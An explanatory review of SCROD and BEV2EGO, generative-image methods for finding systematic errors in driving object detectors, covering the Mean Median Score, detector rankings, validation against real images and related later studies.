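The two images in a SCROD pair differ only slightly in their attributes, but they can differ in many pixels. Turning a car by 10 degrees, for example, changes nearly every pixel of it. Because the tester knows what was meant to change, they don't have to interpret the difference between the images. SCROD also needs only the detector's outputs, so it works on commercial products whose weights are secret.

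SCROD can find only errors that involve the attributes on its list. Augustin and colleagues make this criticism of PromptAttack and similar tools in the DiG-IN paper, and it applies equally to SCROD. No one would have put "watermark" on a list of attributes for apples. A gradient search needs no such list, although the generator still limits what it can find.

The more recent *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to SCROD's control by attribute. Its method lets the user switch named concepts on or off, and the generator changes only the relevant parts of the picture. But the method builds the classifier into the generator, while SCROD can test a finished detector as it is.

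Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a counterfactual can be realistic and change little in the image, yet still be a poor explanation. A classifier's output can have small local irregularities even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change tends to exploit them. They therefore train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow its gradient, so that the search responds to broad trends. They also generate several different counterfactuals for each image, because one change rarely reveals everything that affects a decision.

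Boreiko, Hein and Metzen describe SCROD's errors as brittle, and the purple coupe failure could be an example, since it disappears after a 10-degree rotation. A tester could check by measuring the error rate at every degree from −90 to −70, with several different car images at each angle. If FCOS fails only near −80, the error may last for a few video frames as a car turns. If it fails all the way from −90 to −75, it may miss a car that stays directly ahead. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen suggest varying every attribute one at a time to find the smallest changes that remove an error, but they leave that analysis to future work.

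## Scenes with several cars and the test against real images

In April 2024, Boreiko and colleagues extended SCROD to scenes in which one car can partly hide another. In the new method, BEV2EGO ("bird's-eye view to ego view"), the tester places cars on a map of the road, and the method converts the map into the ego view, a picture of the scene from the driver's position.

### From the road map to the driver's view

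The map in the experiments is a crossroads, with roads 400 units long and 100 wide. SCROD's earlier stages supply the pictures of the cars. A camera matrix then converts positions on the map into positions in the image:

P = K(R | −RC).

C is the camera's position, R is its rotation and K contains the focal length f. In the driver's view the camera looks straight ahead, so a point x units to the side, y units up and z units ahead appears in the image at (f·x/z, f·y/z). Doubling z halves the point's distance from the centre of the image.

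BEV2EGO has only a flat picture of each car, so it shrinks the picture in proportion to the distance instead of applying this matrix to every point of a 3D model, as ordinary graphics software would. A rule of thumb sets the angle at which the camera looks down on the car, which is always between 5 and 15 degrees.

The flat picture also has to show the correct side of the car. A car turned by 45 degrees appears at 45 degrees if it is straight ahead. If it moves to the right without turning, the camera's line of sight to it changes direction, and so does the visible angle. Once the car is as far to the right as it is ahead, the line of sight has turned by 45 degrees, and the car appears at 90 degrees. BEV2EGO calculates this visible angle for each car and passes it to the rotation model.

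### Keeping the cars on the road

The last step is outpainting, for which BEV2EGO also gives the model the road's location. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen trained a ControlNet on about 5,400 photographs from BDD100k, the only ones in that dataset with outlines of both the objects and the road. The training task was the same as SCROD's, except that the network also received the shape of the road. They then combined the ControlNet with the standard inpainting model.

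To see whether this helped, they ran the comparison of four outpainting models mentioned earlier, making nine images for each of the 120 scenes. Segment Anything outlined each car again after outpainting, and the IoU with the original outline showed whether the car had grown. A model that answers questions about pictures checked for an asphalt road and for cars of the right type and colour. A pixel comparison showed how much the inside of each car had changed.

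The standard inpainting model preserved the pixels well but often enlarged the cars. ControlNet alone followed the road but altered the cars, sometimes changing their colour. The LoRA model altered them even more and could place them off the road. The combined model scored best on the outlines and the questions, and preserved the pixels about as well as the inpainting model, so BEV2EGO uses it.

This weakens SCROD's results in generated streets. When FCOS labels a purple coupe a suitcase, part of the reason may be that outpainting changed the coupe. A failure on a car standing on water is also weak evidence about driving. The plain-background results are unaffected because they involve no outpainting. SCROD's own model may do better in this comparison, because it was trained on a larger and more varied set than the 5,400 driving photographs used to train the LoRA model, but Boreiko and colleagues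 did not report testing it. A tester could run the same outline and pixel checks on SCROD's images and discard those in which the car has changed.

### The Mean Median Score

SCROD counted missed and misclassified cars. BEV2EGO instead uses the Mean Median Score (MMS), which depends on how confident the detector is that a car is present:

MMS = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − medianⱼ (maxₖ p(car | xⱼ, bₖ, γᵢ))].

Here xⱼ is the image from seed j, bₖ is one of the detector's boxes and γᵢ is one of n IoU thresholds. Each image contributes the highest confidence for "car" among the boxes whose IoU with the true car is at least γᵢ, or zero if no box qualifies. The score at that threshold is 1 minus the median of these values over the seeds. The MMS is the mean of these scores over all n thresholds, reported on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

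Suppose the nine confidences at an IoU threshold of 0.5 are 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The median is 0.7, so the score is 30. The full MMS averages the scores at ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If the median stays at 0.7 for eight of them but drops to zero for the strictest two because the boxes are slightly misplaced, the MMS is (8 × 30 + 2 × 100)/10 = 44.

For a partly hidden car, a box counts if it fits either the whole car or only the visible part, because detectors differ in which of the two they outline.

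### A different ranking of detectors

Boreiko and colleagues generated 1,200 scenes with two cars each, using nine seeds per scene, for a total of 10,800 images. They drew the first car's position and angle at random and put the second car nearby, facing roughly the same or the opposite way. They also varied the cars' types and colours and the backgrounds. The table lists the five detectors in the main analysis, with SCROD's average error rates on plain backgrounds where available.

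| Detector | mAP on COCO (higher is better) | SCROD error rate | MMS at IoU 0.5 | MMS over ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FasterRCNN2 | 46.7 | 27% | 11.2 | 34.0 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | not tested | 17.6 | 35.8 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 7% | 31.5 | 46.3 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | not tested | 43.2 | 56.4 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 59% | 49.5 | 64.5 |

YOLOv5x6 has the highest mAP but a much worse MMS than FasterRCNN2. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen take this as a reason to test detectors on their weakest subgroups instead of relying on average-case scores. But the MMS in the table is also an average, taken over 1,200 random scenes, so it does not show which detector has the worst subgroups. The MMS ranking of these two detectors also contradicts the SCROD results, in which YOLOv5x6 made about a quarter as many errors as FasterRCNN2.

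Occlusion could explain the reversal, since SCROD had none. It clearly matters in some scenes. YOLOv5n's confidence in a partly hidden blue car, for example, fell from 32% to 0% when the car in front covered slightly more of it. However, the published examples don't show that YOLOv5x6 is especially sensitive to occlusion. It classified a partly hidden sports car on a snowy street as a boat, but it recognised a black sports car behind a green SUV that FasterRCNN2 classified as a boat. Separate scores for the front car and the hidden car would help to show whether occlusion caused the reversal.

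Training resolution probably explains little of the gap. BEV2EGO reduces the resolution of some images by up to a factor of 4, from 512 to 128 pixels across, and YOLOv5x6 was trained on images of 1,280 × 1,280 pixels. But the related model YOLOv5x, which was trained on smaller images, scored almost the same, at 33.1. The change of background may explain more, because many of FasterRCNN2's worst SCROD results involved small cars on plain-coloured backgrounds, which BEV2EGO does not use.

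The MMS may also penalise YOLOv5x6 for giving lower confidences. If one detector finds the car in all nine images with a confidence of 0.65, and another finds it in seven with 0.99 but misses it in two, the first scores 35 and the second scores 1, although only the second missed any cars. mAP does not have this problem because it depends only on the order of a detector's confidences, so halving them all would not change it.

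The full results fit this explanation. All five YOLO models scored between 31.5 and 49.5 at IoU 0.5, while the other five models scored between 8.6 and 17.9, even though some of the YOLO models have a high mAP. This split would appear if YOLO models tended to give lower confidences, but also if they shared a real weakness. A tester could tell these explanations apart by counting missed cars at a fixed confidence threshold, or by first adjusting each detector's confidences on real photographs so that 0.7 means the same for all of them.

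Comparisons within one detector avoid most of this difficulty. Sports cars were the hardest type for four of the five detectors in the table, and smart cars for YOLOv8n. Across all ten detectors, black sports cars had the worst average score of the 55 combinations of type and colour (39.8), and blue sedans had the best (18.0). The most serious failure SCROD found also involved black sports cars, on a plain blue background. They remain difficult in street scenes, which suggests that the plain background was not the only cause, though the generator may simply be bad at black sports cars. Highways gave the worst average for four of the five car types, which is more worrying for driving than a failure on a beach.

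### The check against real cars

Checking whether results on generated images hold for real ones would ideally involve photographs of the same scenes. Boreiko and colleagues point out that no dataset has real scenes that match theirs, with labels for every car's position, angle, colour and type. They therefore tested only occlusion. They cut cars out of real photographs and moved one over another by varying amounts, which gave 600 frames on six backgrounds. They compared the MMS on these frames with the MMS on generated cars within 10 degrees of a side view.

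The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over the levels of occlusion, it was 0.91 for the five main detectors. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five gives 0.9, so these detectors ranked in almost the same order on real and generated frames. For all ten detectors the average was 0.66, which corresponds to a typical shift of two or three places.

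Boreiko, Hein and Metzen conclude from both figures that their findings carry over well to real images. The first figure supports the narrower claim that generated side views can show roughly how these five detectors compare as occlusion increases. It also makes it less likely that generator artefacts caused the new ranking of FasterRCNN2 and YOLOv5x6. But part of the agreement may come from the metric, because a detector that gives low confidences everywhere will have a poor MMS on both sets of images, whether or not it fails on the same cars.

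The check also doesn't cover individual systematic errors, such as a particular colour against a particular background. It leaves out front and rear views, where most detectors did particularly badly on SUVs, and the "real" frames are themselves collages. Because a rank correlation doesn't compare the size of the scores, it would still be 1 if every detector did twice as badly on generated images as on real ones.

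### Later tests by other researchers

Two later studies offer independent evidence, though on different tasks. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that find vehicles in images taken from directly above. They generated 5,453 images with Google's Imagen 3, varying the type of scene, season and weather. Another model then labelled each image by what it showed, so that an image that did not match its prompt still got a suitable label. Two models proposed 53,885 boxes around the vehicles, and a person approved 31,519 of them.

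Panev and colleagues trained three detectors on each of three real datasets. On the generated images, all nine models were weak on urban scenes and seven were weak on industrial scenes. The researchers then collected about 2,000 real photographs for each weak scene type, added the relevant ones to the training data and retrained the detectors. Average precision at an IoU of 0.5 (AP50) rose by 1.7 to 13.4 percentage points in eight of the nine cases.

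Panev and colleagues say that the weaknesses on synthetic images closely match real ones, but their evidence is indirect, because they measured the retrained detectors' gains of up to 13 points on the generated images. The gains show that real and generated cities have enough in common for photographs of real cities to improve detection in generated ones, but not that the retrained detectors find more vehicles in real cities. Equal numbers of randomly chosen images helped less and often did harm. However, those images came from another aerial dataset or from COCO, which is not aerial, so random photographs from the same sources as the targeted ones would have been a fairer control.

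In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compared how detectors perform on real and generated street images. Open-vocabulary detectors search for whatever a text prompt describes, such as "object on the street". The researchers took 179 real street photographs, each with one labelled object on the road, and used a diffusion model to replace the object with something strange. They discarded failed images by hand and kept 3,539. With the prompt "object", the detector Grounding DINO missed 14% of the real objects and 16% of the generated ones.

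Similar averages could still hide failures in different scenes, so Mütze and colleagues also counted the misses in each scene. They made four synthetic versions of the dataset with slightly different generator settings. The real and synthetic counts correlated at 0.44 to 0.61, while the counts from the synthetic versions correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.96. This matters for SCROD and BEV2EGO because both treat a failure that recurs over many seeds as systematic, and generated images can agree with one another much more closely than with real images. But some of the difference in correlation is probably noise, because the real dataset has only one image of each scene and the synthetic versions have 20.

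Mütze and colleagues then placed objects at random points on the road, making 2,000 images per scene. The misses formed clusters, even when the object was always a robot. Location therefore seemed to matter more than the kind of object, but the blind spots varied between scenes and between detectors. BEV2EGO's main advance over SCROD is that it can place a car anywhere on the road, but its published analysis breaks the scores down by type, colour, background and angle, not by position.

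### Where the approach stood in 2026

Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed 91 studies and judged the field to be at an early stage. The 27 limitations they list include high computing requirements and poor results on things that are rare in the training data. The second is a problem for a method meant to test rare subgroups. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, still found far less work on using synthetic images to test detectors than on using them for training. They add that conclusions from a synthetic test are only as reliable as the images are faithful to real conditions.

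Tests of newer driving generators provide a rough measure of that fidelity. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) describes a generated copy of the whole nuScenes validation set, on which an existing detector kept 82% of its performance on the real data. *WorldLens* (2025) also uses the drop in an existing model's score to measure the gap between generated and real driving video. Both papers treat a worse score as a fault of the generator, whereas SCROD and BEV2EGO treat it as a fault of the detector. The score alone cannot show which interpretation is right, so the tester also needs real images of comparable scenes.

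In *AUTHENTICATION* (2025), other researchers search for failures more directly by using the detector's own loss to guide the outpainting. The car stays the same, and the new surroundings tend to make the detector fail. This should take fewer images than SCROD's exhaustive search, but the surroundings may contain patterns that cause the detector to fail and seldom occur on a road.

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen suggested using the errors they found for training. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) applies a similar idea. An agent based on GPT-6 receives a list of the object categories on which a detector is weak and edits driving scenes to include them. A video generator turns the edited scenes into training data, and the next round targets whatever the retrained detector still does badly. At the higher of two resolutions, adding the full set of generated videos gave a better mAP on the nuScenes validation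 set than training on real data alone. This is firmer evidence of a practical benefit than Panev and colleagues' gains because the validation images are real, but it does not test whether failures first found on synthetic images also occur on real ones.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a rival approach, searching for systematic errors in real photographs instead of generated images. A language model proposes descriptions of possible failures, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a second model scores how well each object in the photographs fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. To evaluate it, the researchers built a benchmark from about 12,000 real images, on which experts defined 21 groups of detection errors and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. On average, about seven of the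 method's top ten results were correct. The method can find only failures that the photographs contain, so it does not replace SCROD for rare combinations. But a benchmark of this kind could show whether a synthetic test finds the same weaknesses that people have found in real images.

SCROD and BEV2EGO seem to have had little direct influence on this work. The code for BEV2EGO is public, but neither Panev and colleagues nor Mütze and colleagues cite either method, and both groups built their own pipelines.
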